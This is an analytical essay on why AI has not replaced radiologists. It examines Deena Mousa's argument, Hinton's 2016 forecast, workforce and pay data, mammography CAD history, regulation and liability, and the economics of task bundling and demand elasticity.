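# What Deena Mousa's radiology case implies for forecasts of AI job loss

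## The essay and the prediction it tests

Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays, CT scans, ultrasounds and other medical images to help diagnose disease. They have become a standard example in debates about AI and employment because many people expected software to replace them early, and it hasn't. Deena Mousa, then a lead researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay to explain why it hasn't. The newsletter of the magazine Works in Progress published it on 25 September 2025 as *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, while the magazine itself uses the title *The algorithm will see you now*. Another newsletter, Understanding AI, reprinted it as a guest post.

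Technology executives brought up the radiology example several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and a White House paper on AI and the economy also mentioned it, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article that a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania reposted. The example appeals to forecasters because, as Mousa reasons, radiologists should have been among the first to suffer if the most extreme predictions about AI and jobs were true.

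### Why the job looked easy to automate

Po-Hao Chen, a diagnostic radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN that nearly every X-ray, CT scan and MRI in the United States is available in digital form. A developer therefore needs no robot or new sensor, and hospitals hold years of old images that a model can learn from. Interpreting these images is largely pattern recognition, which deep learning (the training of large neural networks on many examples) does well.

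Researchers can also score the work with a benchmark, a standardized test that compares a model with humans or other models on a fixed set of cases. In radiology, they typically collect a set of scans, have the model and some doctors judge them, and compare the two on sensitivity (the share of sick patients correctly identified as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy).

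CheXNet, a 2017 model, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Mousa points out that it is free, runs on a single consumer graphics card and classifies a scan in under a second. Companies such as Lunit, Aidoc and Qure.ai have since released models that detect hundreds of diseases and are faster and more accurate than radiologists on benchmarks. Buying such a model looks like an easy choice when a radiologist earns half a million dollars a year.

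### What Hinton predicted, and what he advised

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, drew the conclusion before CheXNet existed. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) that Hinton compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Hinton shared the stage with Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other eminent AI researchers, that nobody pushed back, and that he himself found the argument compelling.

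The advice made sense given Hinton's timeline. A radiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started one in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected machines to outperform radiologists. His five-year forecast ran to 2021 and his ten-year forecast to 2026.

Hinton has partly withdrawn the statement. In 2025 he told the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. That narrower claim isn't a forecast about employment, so unfilled radiology jobs can't count against it. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2016 remarks, because the coyote comparison and the advice to stop training people were both about radiology as a career.

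Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI will perform the diagnostic task without human help, from his prescription, that medicine should stop training radiologists. A task is one activity within a job, such as interpreting a scan, while an occupation is the whole set of tasks, duties and responsibilities that employers hire one kind of worker to carry out. Hinton was an authority on whether a machine could do the task. To draw a conclusion about the occupation, he also needed to answer questions about medicine, law and economics: whether good test results would carry over to hospitals, whether the law and insurers would let software work alone, how much of a radiologist's job the task makes up, and whether cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans.

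For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors listed five roles in medical imaging that would stay with humans in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when the doctor has information the machine wasn't given. They said radiologists might not keep these roles, because other specialists might take them over or a new kind of doctor might appear who both reads the scan and analyzes the biopsy.

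Hinton's prediction, as distinct from his prescription, has received some credit. Rogé Karma, in The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, calls him "half right". Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foresight about the technology, since AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. Both verdicts are fair for the findings that the models cover. But when Mousa wrote, most radiology models looked for a single finding in a single type of image. A model might beat a radiologist at spotting lung nodules on a chest CT and offer nothing on the rest of the scan. By Mousa's account, Gans judged Hinton right only in direction, because there were still few uses in which AI diagnosed reliably.

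### Radiologists' jobs, pay and training places

Displacement is a fall in demand for human labor in an occupation because machines do the work. It can show up as fewer jobs, less hiring or lower pay. American radiologists have so far seen none of these.

Karma puts the growth in the number of radiologists since 2016 at 17 percent. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. The two may be counting different groups of doctors. Either figure means slow growth, between about 1 and 1.6 percent a year, and claims of record demand rest more on vacancies and pay than on headcount. Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing a recruiting platform's data, reports that there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists in May 2026, and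 that 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the field to grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, the second-highest of any medical specialty and over 48 percent more than in 2015. The ranking is slightly off, because Medscape, a medical news company that surveys doctors' incomes, revised its 2025 results that July and moved radiology down to third, at $526,000 (Radiology Business, *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*). Radiologists were third again in the next survey, at $571,000 (AuntMinnie, *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*). That is a rise of about 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for physicians as a whole. Pay has clearly risen, although inflation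 accounts for part of the increase since 2015. The exact ranks are less reliable, because only some 220 radiologists answered the earlier survey, and the specialty had ranked sixth the year before.

Mousa reports that 1,208 residency positions were offered in 2025 across all radiology specialties, a record and 4 percent more than in 2024. NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), the official account of the scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals, lists that number as the total for diagnostic radiology alone. Interventional radiologists, who carry out procedures guided by live images, have their own programs. The table takes the number of positions from NRMP and the number filled from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. It leaves out a few dozen positions for doctors who already have some residency training.

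| Year | Diagnostic places offered | Diagnostic places filled | Interventional places offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 168 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 176 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 188 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 202 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 238 |

Hospitals clearly did not follow Hinton's advice, and radiology residency places reached another record in 2026. But the record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because first-year residency places across American medicine have risen for 28 years in a row. Between 2022 and 2026, diagnostic radiology places grew by about 10 percent, compared with about 13 percent for all specialties together. Interventional radiology places grew by 42 percent from a small base, but that branch involves the most manual work and is the least exposed to software that reads images.

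Meanwhile, fewer people are applying to train in radiology. APDR, the association of radiology program directors, found the pool of diagnostic applicants 15.5 percent smaller than in 2023, and Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) also reported fewer applicants for more places. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement by AI puts medical students off and could make the shortage worse. The applicant counts don't show why the pool shrank, so her explanation remains a guess. The decline still affects how to interpret radiologists' salaries, because pay rises when too few people train as well as when demand grows.

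The supply of software has grown much faster than the number of radiologists. Mousa counts over 700 radiology models cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, or about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. That was a conservative count even then. By the end of 2025, radiology had 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list, according to an analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, which is consistent with Karma's "more than 1,000". Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the total for all specialties passed 1,600 in September 2026, with radiology still in the lead. If radiology's share has held, it now has over 1,200. Clearance allows a company to sell a tool but doesn't show that hospitals use it much.

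Over a decade, cleared tools multiplied while radiologists' jobs and pay grew. That is enough to show that the 2016 prescription was wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how AI affected those jobs and pay. Over the same years, Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and both changes would have raised demand for scans even without AI. Nobody can observe how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without these tools.

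### Mousa's explanation and its limits

Mousa gives three reasons why radiologists have kept their jobs. Models that beat humans on benchmarks tend to perform worse in hospitals. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover software that works without a physician. Reading images takes less than half of a radiologist's time, so even an accurate model replaces only a small part of the job.

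All of this explains only why the work did not shrink. To explain why it should grow, Mousa also needs her argument that doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. The distinction matters when she generalizes to other occupations, because she predicts growth there and not just survival. She writes that many jobs have diverse tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, meaning that people want much more of a service when its price or the wait for it falls. In such jobs, "we should expect software to initially lead to more human work, not less".

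Many jobs do not meet the conditions. Mousa names one such field, content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. She believes that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs look more like radiology. She may well be right, but she does not check this job by job, and anyone who wants to apply the rule to accountants or programmers would first need to check whether those jobs meet the conditions.

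Mousa limits her claim with the word "initially", whereas CNN's headline presented radiology as a case study in why AI won't replace human workers, with no time limit. She calls the case a useful model for the first years of AI systems that score well on the tasks of a given career, and says it shows that AI will not necessarily dominate every field in that period, at least until the common hurdles are overcome. She doesn't specify how many years she means, though the heading of her closing section refers to a first decade. She also concedes that sharp increases in AI capabilities could change the picture, and that models able to handle many tasks at once may cover more of what a radiologist sees. She thinks better models alone will not remove some hurdles, because someone has to counsel the patient and carry the malpractice risk, and regulators have to give their approval.

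Her thesis therefore conflicts with forecasts that AI will eliminate occupations like radiology within a few years of beating humans on benchmarks for that work. It is compatible with those occupations shrinking later, or with much more capable systems shortening the delay. Herpfer, who draws a similar lesson from radiologists, told Fortune that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI does not reach artificial general intelligence.

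## Why accurate models did not quickly replace human readers

Two of Mousa's three reasons concern deployment lag, the time between when a model can do a task in tests and when it does that task routinely at work. Better models remove some of the obstacles that cause this lag, so a forecaster who expects fast progress can give those less weight. The other obstacles depend on regulators, insurers and hospitals, which won't necessarily move faster when models improve.

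### Covering the whole image

Mousa points out that most models in 2025 looked for a single finding, so a radiologist who wanted help with a full day's work would have had to switch between dozens of them. Platforms that bundle the models return a list of separate answers rather than a description of the image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60 percent of models but only a minority of American imaging. Developers concentrated on these conditions partly because they had too few annotated examples of rarer scans.

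A better model would remove this obstacle, and developers are trying to build one. They start from foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large datasets and can then serve many purposes. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the imaging company Harrison.ai, describes one model that drafts a report from the images, earlier scans and the patient's clinical context. It also notes that most such projects handle only one type of image, usually the chest X-ray.

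Results outside the chest X-ray are still poor. *RadMatch* (2026) counted significant errors in reports drafted by 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. The best X-ray models made 0.37 significant errors per report on a collection of mostly normal images. On emergency and inpatient images, they made 2.08 per report, while the radiologists' reports contained an average of 2.9 significant findings. The CT comparison included one fixed text used as the report for every patient, and the models did worse than that text in 38 of 41 runs.

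General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have improved faster. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a benchmark of difficult cases, GPT-5 diagnosed 30 percent correctly and board-certified radiologists 83 percent. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* later reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 57 percent on the same benchmark, more than the trainees. The team then wrote a second version with 200 cases, which takes a model's stated confidence into account and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models scored 758. The best model's score thus rose from about 36 percent of the radiologists' score to about 77 percent, though the two ratios are only roughly comparable because the test and scoring changed. Many models still gave wrong findings while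 stating full confidence.

Two narrower tests from October 2026 gave contrasting results. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 scored over 85 percent in almost all settings at judging whether medical images line up, a quality control task rather than a diagnostic one. Models only months older sometimes did barely better than chance. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases, each with a feature known to defeat pattern matching, and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Because they chose the cases for difficulty, their result doesn't show how often this happens in routine practice. The failure still matters for replacement, because a radiologist has to report the second and third findings too.

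The best research systems no longer use a separate model for each finding. Most products on sale still do, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece by Seth, a neuroradiologist who works for the software company Rad AI.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

A model that covers the whole image must also work on images from hospitals outside its training data. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, though a drop that large isn't typical. Some of the drop comes from overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training images that don't hold elsewhere, and some comes from differences in scanners and record-keeping.

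Developers often do not test whether a model works at more than one hospital. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. Training datasets also tend to leave out blurred, dark or ambiguous images, so they are easier to read than the scans a hospital handles every day. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because of the bright streaks they leave on the scan.

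Training on images from many hospitals should shrink the drop in performance, but each hospital still has to test the model on its own scanners and patients, and test it again when it buys new equipment. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast screening software, names such drift as one of two problems it had to solve before its software could work without a radiologist. Testing takes time even when the model is excellent, though many hospitals can do it at once.

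### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography (breast X-rays) provides a longer record of what happens after software performs well in tests. In the 1990s, developers produced computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect. In trials, radiologists who used the software were more accurate than those who didn't, and the FDA approved it in 1998.

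Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of CAD in 2001 according to Mousa, or in 2002 according to Orenstein in the magazine Radiology Today. The supplement was $7 per screening mammogram. In 2001 radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. By 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of mammograms, a share they had already reached among Medicare patients in 2008.

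Computer-aided detection (CAD) showed no clear benefit in a study of about 430,000 screening mammograms, taken from more than 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, biopsies rose by about 20 percent, while cancers found went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, a difference chance could easily explain. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

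Larger studies made it less likely that the early study had missed a benefit. In a study of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers, summarized in NEJM Clinician, the software left sensitivity unchanged and raised the share of women called back from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The rate had risen much more at the original seven clinics, from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, so the early study probably exaggerated the harm. The move from film to digital images did not help either. Across some 626,000 digital screens between 2003 and 2009, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software.

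Mousa calls CAD much worse than a second human reader, citing a review in which second readers caught more cancers and slightly lowered callbacks. The randomized evidence is more favorable to CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Both arrangements caught about 87 or 88 percent of the cancers, and the single reader with CAD called back slightly more women.

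Doctors may have relied too much on the software, which would help explain the poor results in clinics. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast screening specialists who read mammograms with the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a different group who read the same films without marks found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, perhaps because readers assumed that a film without marks showed no cancer. A more accurate model would mislead readers less often, but it would also give them less reason to keep looking for its mistakes.

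Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research therefore want radiologists and AI to stop judging the same image together. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose several ways to divide the work, including one in which software clears normal cases alone and passes the others to a radiologist. This arrangement avoids the confusion of shared judgment but, unlike CAD, requires legal permission.

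Clinics were slow to give up CAD. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that more than 92 percent of American imaging facilities still used it in 2016. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018, and UCLA Health puts the unnecessary cost by then at more than $400 million a year. Wide adoption therefore doesn't prove that a tool is beneficial or that it replaces radiologists, who still read every one of those mammograms. Current usage figures call for the same caution. Mousa cites an estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of those piloting or deploying it reported a high degree of success.

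### Permission, liability and payment

The FDA sets different requirements for imaging software depending on whether a doctor reads the image. A licensed physician must review and sign the output of an assistive tool, and the tool's maker mainly has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. An autonomous tool may issue a result without this review. According to Mousa, its maker must also prove that the software will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual machine or falls outside its competence, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

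Mousa's example of an autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, so it is an ophthalmology tool, not strictly a radiology one. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with the disease. The software needs two photographs centered on the macula, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. A better model could work under looser limits, but its maker would have to collect evidence for each looser limit.

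A company doesn't always need new approval when it retrains a model, although Mousa says it does. American rules require a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often counts as one. But in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the company sets out which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it must reach. It can then release those updates without applying again. Such a plan shortens the wait for routine retraining, but it doesn't let a company turn an assistive tool into an autonomous one.

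Permission to sell an autonomous tool does not settle who pays for its mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Mousa reports that insurance contracts now often limit coverage to readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". She does not say how many hospitals have such policies.

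Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, avoided the problem by promising to reimburse clinics for damages from misclassification if they use the device exactly as its label prescribes. Seth points out that most radiology vendors instead disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Greater accuracy should make such a promise cheaper, but insurers price risk from past claims, and they will have few to learn from until hospitals use autonomous tools.

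Payment is the last of these institutional steps, and it can matter a great deal, as CAD use grew rapidly after Medicare started paying for it. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools*, reports that hospitals can use existing Medicare codes to bill for two newly cleared Qure.ai programs, which search routine chest CTs for lung nodules and for calcium in the heart's arteries. The codes cover an extra analysis of a scan but do not pay for a scan that no physician has read, so Yesil's claim that the payment barrier has "just collapsed" is overstated with regard to replacement.

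### What regulators allowed in 2026

In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, one of the first of its kind to use a foundation model. Although the underlying model was trained on a broad range of chest X-rays, the clearance covers only four categories of findings, and only as an aid to interpretation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

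Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in June the FDA gave a "breakthrough device" designation to an Aidoc feature that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. Harrison.ai's drafting software received the same designation in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's dealings with a company but does not allow it to sell the product. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that 16 percent of breakthrough devices have reached the market. It also says that a radiologist will review, edit and approve every report, so even if the software reached the market, it would be another tool for assisting radiologists.

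European regulators have gone further. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported in 2022 that Oxipit had obtained clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. In September 2026 Vara announced the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. European programs have two readers look at every mammogram, and about 97 percent of the images are normal, so the software could take over a large amount of work. At least one radiologist still reads any examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. A monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading if these measures leave set limits.

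The evidence behind the certificate is less direct than the announcement suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested radiologists reading with AI support, not software working alone. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, which could have skewed the comparison. Screening programs do not have to adopt the new mode, and whether they may depends on national guidelines. Vara does not expect clinics to switch at once.

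### Mitchell Katz and the radiologists' reply

Some hospital managers think regulation is already the only obstacle to replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel on 25 March 2026 that if the rules changed, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He proposed that software read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

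Another hospital chief on the panel, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the software his hospitals use is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That figure is low partly because cancer is rare among screened women. In the data from the 43 clinics, radiologists' negative readings missed a cancer about 10 times in 10,000. The software would compare well if Lubarsky counted misses the same way and over the same year of follow-up, but his remark on the panel isn't enough to establish that.

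Radiologists answered angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that the technology isn't ready and that the savings would be trivial, because radiology labor is less than 1 percent of the department's budget. Brunner also expects lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any rule change, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

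Suhail's warning is too sweeping to apply to clearing normal mammograms, which a European certifying body has since judged safe enough to permit under monitoring. Katz's claim is also too sweeping, because screening mammograms are only one part of radiology and the CT results in *RadMatch* don't support extending the argument to the rest. If Vara is right that its software was the first certified for this job, no regulator anywhere had certified any when Katz spoke, so changing New York's rules would not have been enough. Brunner's last point is a partial concession to Katz, because a political fight over the rules matters only if the rules are preventing something.

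### Three dates instead of one

A forecast about AI and a job should give separate dates for capability, permission and routine use. Hinton's 2016 forecast dated only the first. The intervals between them vary too much to assume a standard delay. CAD was approved in 1998, spread slowly until Medicare paid for it, and then reached most Medicare mammograms within about six years. It could spread that fast because radiologists still read the images. Permission took longer for Vara's software. PRAIM enrolled its first women in July 2021, the certificate for working alone came five years later, and routine use in that mode has not yet begun.

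The capability lag is shrinking fastest, as general-purpose models gain on radiologists with each release. The permission lag is shrinking in Europe for narrow jobs such as clearing normal screens. In the United States, change plans have made updates quicker, but the radiology products that moved forward in 2026 all keep a physician in charge. The wait for malpractice cover or for payment without a physician's reading shows little sign of shortening yet. A forecaster who expects AI to improve twice as fast should bring the first date forward a good deal and the second only somewhat, and should look for new insurance contracts and screening guidelines before moving the third.

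## Why automating a task need not shrink an occupation

Mousa thinks that even if regulators, insurers and hospitals removed every obstacle to software that reads scans without a radiologist, radiologists might end up busier, because they have other tasks and because demand for scans would grow. Both claims are plausible, but the figures that determine how many jobs would be protected are less certain than her essay suggests.

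### How much of the job is reading

In Works in Progress, Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes how University of British Columbia researchers had a trained observer follow 14 radiologists in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours, all on day shifts. The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time on interpretation, 12.7 percent on protocols (deciding how to carry out the scans that doctors request) and 7.1 percent on personal matters. They spent the other 43.8 percent supervising scans, teaching, attending meetings, consulting other doctors, caring for patients and performing procedures guided by live images.

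One reader objected in the comments at Works in Progress that the total shouldn't include meals and personal time, and that much of the rest is teaching and interventional work, which many radiologists don't do. Removing personal time raises the share of time spent reading images only to 39 percent. The reader is partly right about interventional work, because the study counted image-guided procedures performed by diagnostic radiologists, though it deliberately excluded interventional radiologists. A radiologist who neither teaches nor does procedures would spend more of the day reading.

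In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025), a professor of radiology at Stanford, estimates that radiologists spend 66.7 percent of their time performing and interpreting studies. He got this figure by averaging the Vancouver results with results from a study of a neuroradiology fellow at an academic hospital. His category also includes carrying out procedures, so his measure is broader than Mousa's and does not correct it. Because both studies lean toward academic hospitals, he also tests a figure of 80 percent.

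The difference matters a good deal for a forecast. If software did all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 36 percent fewer radiologist hours on Mousa's figure and 67 percent fewer on Langlotz's. Keeping every radiologist busy with the remaining work would take 57 percent more scans on her figure and three times as many on his. Some work remains either way, so Mousa is right that automating one task doesn't eliminate the occupation. But she also writes that models replace only a small share of the job, and even 36 percent isn't small. Her example of talking to patients is also weak, because Langlotz estimates that this takes 0.2 percent of radiologists' time.

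### Whether the job divides into tasks at all

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that adding up tasks can settle whether automation will shrink an occupation. In a post quoted at length in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, he notes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers keep growing, although he knows of no identified task at which they beat it. He suspects that the hardest parts of a job lie at the boundaries between tasks, so a list of tasks leaves them out. People easily see this in their own jobs but overlook it in other people's. If he is right, benchmarks are weak evidence about replacement, because a researcher who specifies a task precisely enough to score it has already removed much of what makes the job hard.

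His premise overstated AI's abilities, as *Radiology's Last Exam* showed a few months later when radiologists clearly outperformed GPT-5. Second Thoughts also lists several simpler explanations for the growing workforce, including slow adoption and regulation. But the idea about boundaries doesn't depend on the premise. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives the example of CheXpert, a tool for reading chest X-rays that could not process the medical histories and conversations radiologists use to interpret a scan. Developers can move such a boundary, as Harrison.ai did by giving its model the patient's clinical context.

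The economist Luis Garicano treats a job as a set of tasks and asks how easily an employer can separate them. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or take it over while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs the employer little, so AI takes one over and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, separating them costs too much, so the worker keeps both tasks and performs better with AI's help.

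In The Atlantic, Rogé Karma contrasts jobs whose tasks depend on one another with jobs whose tasks can be separated. A trial lawyer may spend most of her time on preparation that a language model could do, but she has to prepare the case herself to be able to answer the judge and cross-examine witnesses without a script. A recruiter who uses AI to sift résumés can interview candidates and negotiate offers as well as before.

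Garicano places radiology among the strong bundles in a July 2026 talk summarized by Princeton BCF, the university's finance center, arguing that the job combines talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. That description fits a complicated cancer scan better than a normal screening mammogram, which seldom gives anyone a reason to call the radiologist. Langlotz cites research in which software identified up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal and in no need of human review. Radiology therefore looks like a strong bundle for difficult cases and a weak one for easy cases. Data on pay and hiring can't settle whether radiology is a strong bundle, because the theory is supposed to explain those outcomes.

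*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that a strong bundle can also preserve the senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. In radiology, trainees might hold that role. Langlotz compares software that drafts reports to a trainee who writes the first version for a senior doctor to check.

Where the bundle does hold, automating one task can make the worker more valuable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that multiplies the quality of each task to get a job's output, so doing one task badly lowers the output of the whole job. Suppose a job has three equal tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has 50 percent more time for each of the others, and their combined contribution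 is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Total output then rises even if the machine does its task only half as well as the worker did.

Firms do not necessarily employ more workers when each worker becomes more valuable, because the number of jobs depends on demand for what they make. Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker.

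### When cheaper scans mean more work

A health system needs L = Q × h radiologist hours, where Q is the number of scans and h is the hours per scan. AI lowers h, and its effect on L depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in scans when their price or waiting time falls by one percent. If the price or waiting time falls in proportion to h, Q is proportional to h^(−ε) and L to h^(1−ε). The table shows what happens when h falls by 33 percent.

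| Elasticity (ε) | Change in scans | Change in radiologist hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +49% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +82% | +22% |

When the elasticity is above 1, radiologists work more hours in total even though each scan takes less time. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using an input more efficiently raises total use of it. Imas gives the classic example of coal, whose consumption soared after steam engines began to use it more efficiently.

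The assumption about price favors Mousa's argument, because patients and insurers also pay for the scanner, the technologist and the building. If a radiologist's time made up a third of the price, a 33 percent saving in that time would lower the price by only 11 percent, and ε would have to be about 3.4 to keep radiologists' total hours from falling. Mousa would reply that demand also depends on how long patients wait, and that faster reading can shorten the wait a great deal.

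### What happened when hospitals went digital

Her evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of switching. Other departments that digitized cut the median wait for an X-ray report from 76 to 38 hours for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 hours for admitted patients. Hospitals laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and doctors ordered more scans per visit. Mousa's best example is the whole-body CT scan, which trauma patients received only in exceptional cases until the early 2000s but is now a common choice.

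Even if faster reading caused all of that growth, the figures don't show that demand was elastic enough to increase total reading hours. With 60 percent more scans, hours would have risen by 26 percent given the X-ray gain in productivity, but fallen by 19 percent given the CT gain. The implied elasticities are about 2 and 0.7, and the Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1. The calculation is rough because it applies one Canadian hospital's productivity gains to all American imaging.

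Other causes probably explain some of the growth. A radiologist who praised the essay in the comments at Works in Progress disputed only this point, recalling that CT and MRI use was growing long before digitization. AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase* reports that the average American radiologist's workload was already 25.1 percent higher in 2002–2003 than in 1991–1992.

Better scanners also gave doctors new reasons to order scans and gave radiologists more to look at in each one. *The effects of changes in utilization and technological advancements* reports that the number of CT and MRI studies at one American institution rose from 84,409 in 1999 to 147,336 in 2010, while the number of images rose about tenfold. The average study therefore contained nearly six times as many images. The extra images raise h, and a forecast that only subtracts the time AI saves leaves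 out that increase.

Insurance and payment rules also affect how many scans patients get. Mousa's 60 percent figure is a rate per insured patient, so it doesn't simply reflect growth in the number of people with insurance, but it could still reflect older patients or more generous payment. In 2013, hospitals in England began to receive separate payments, of £45 to £748, for certain outpatient scans, a change that did not make reading any faster. Hayes and colleagues found that the use of these scans among patients with suspected cancer rose 134 percent, according to Healthcare Economist (2024), though part of the increase came from hospitals recording scans they had previously left out. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a British review, attributes growth in imaging of 3.2 percent a year to an older population, more patients with several illnesses and more screening.

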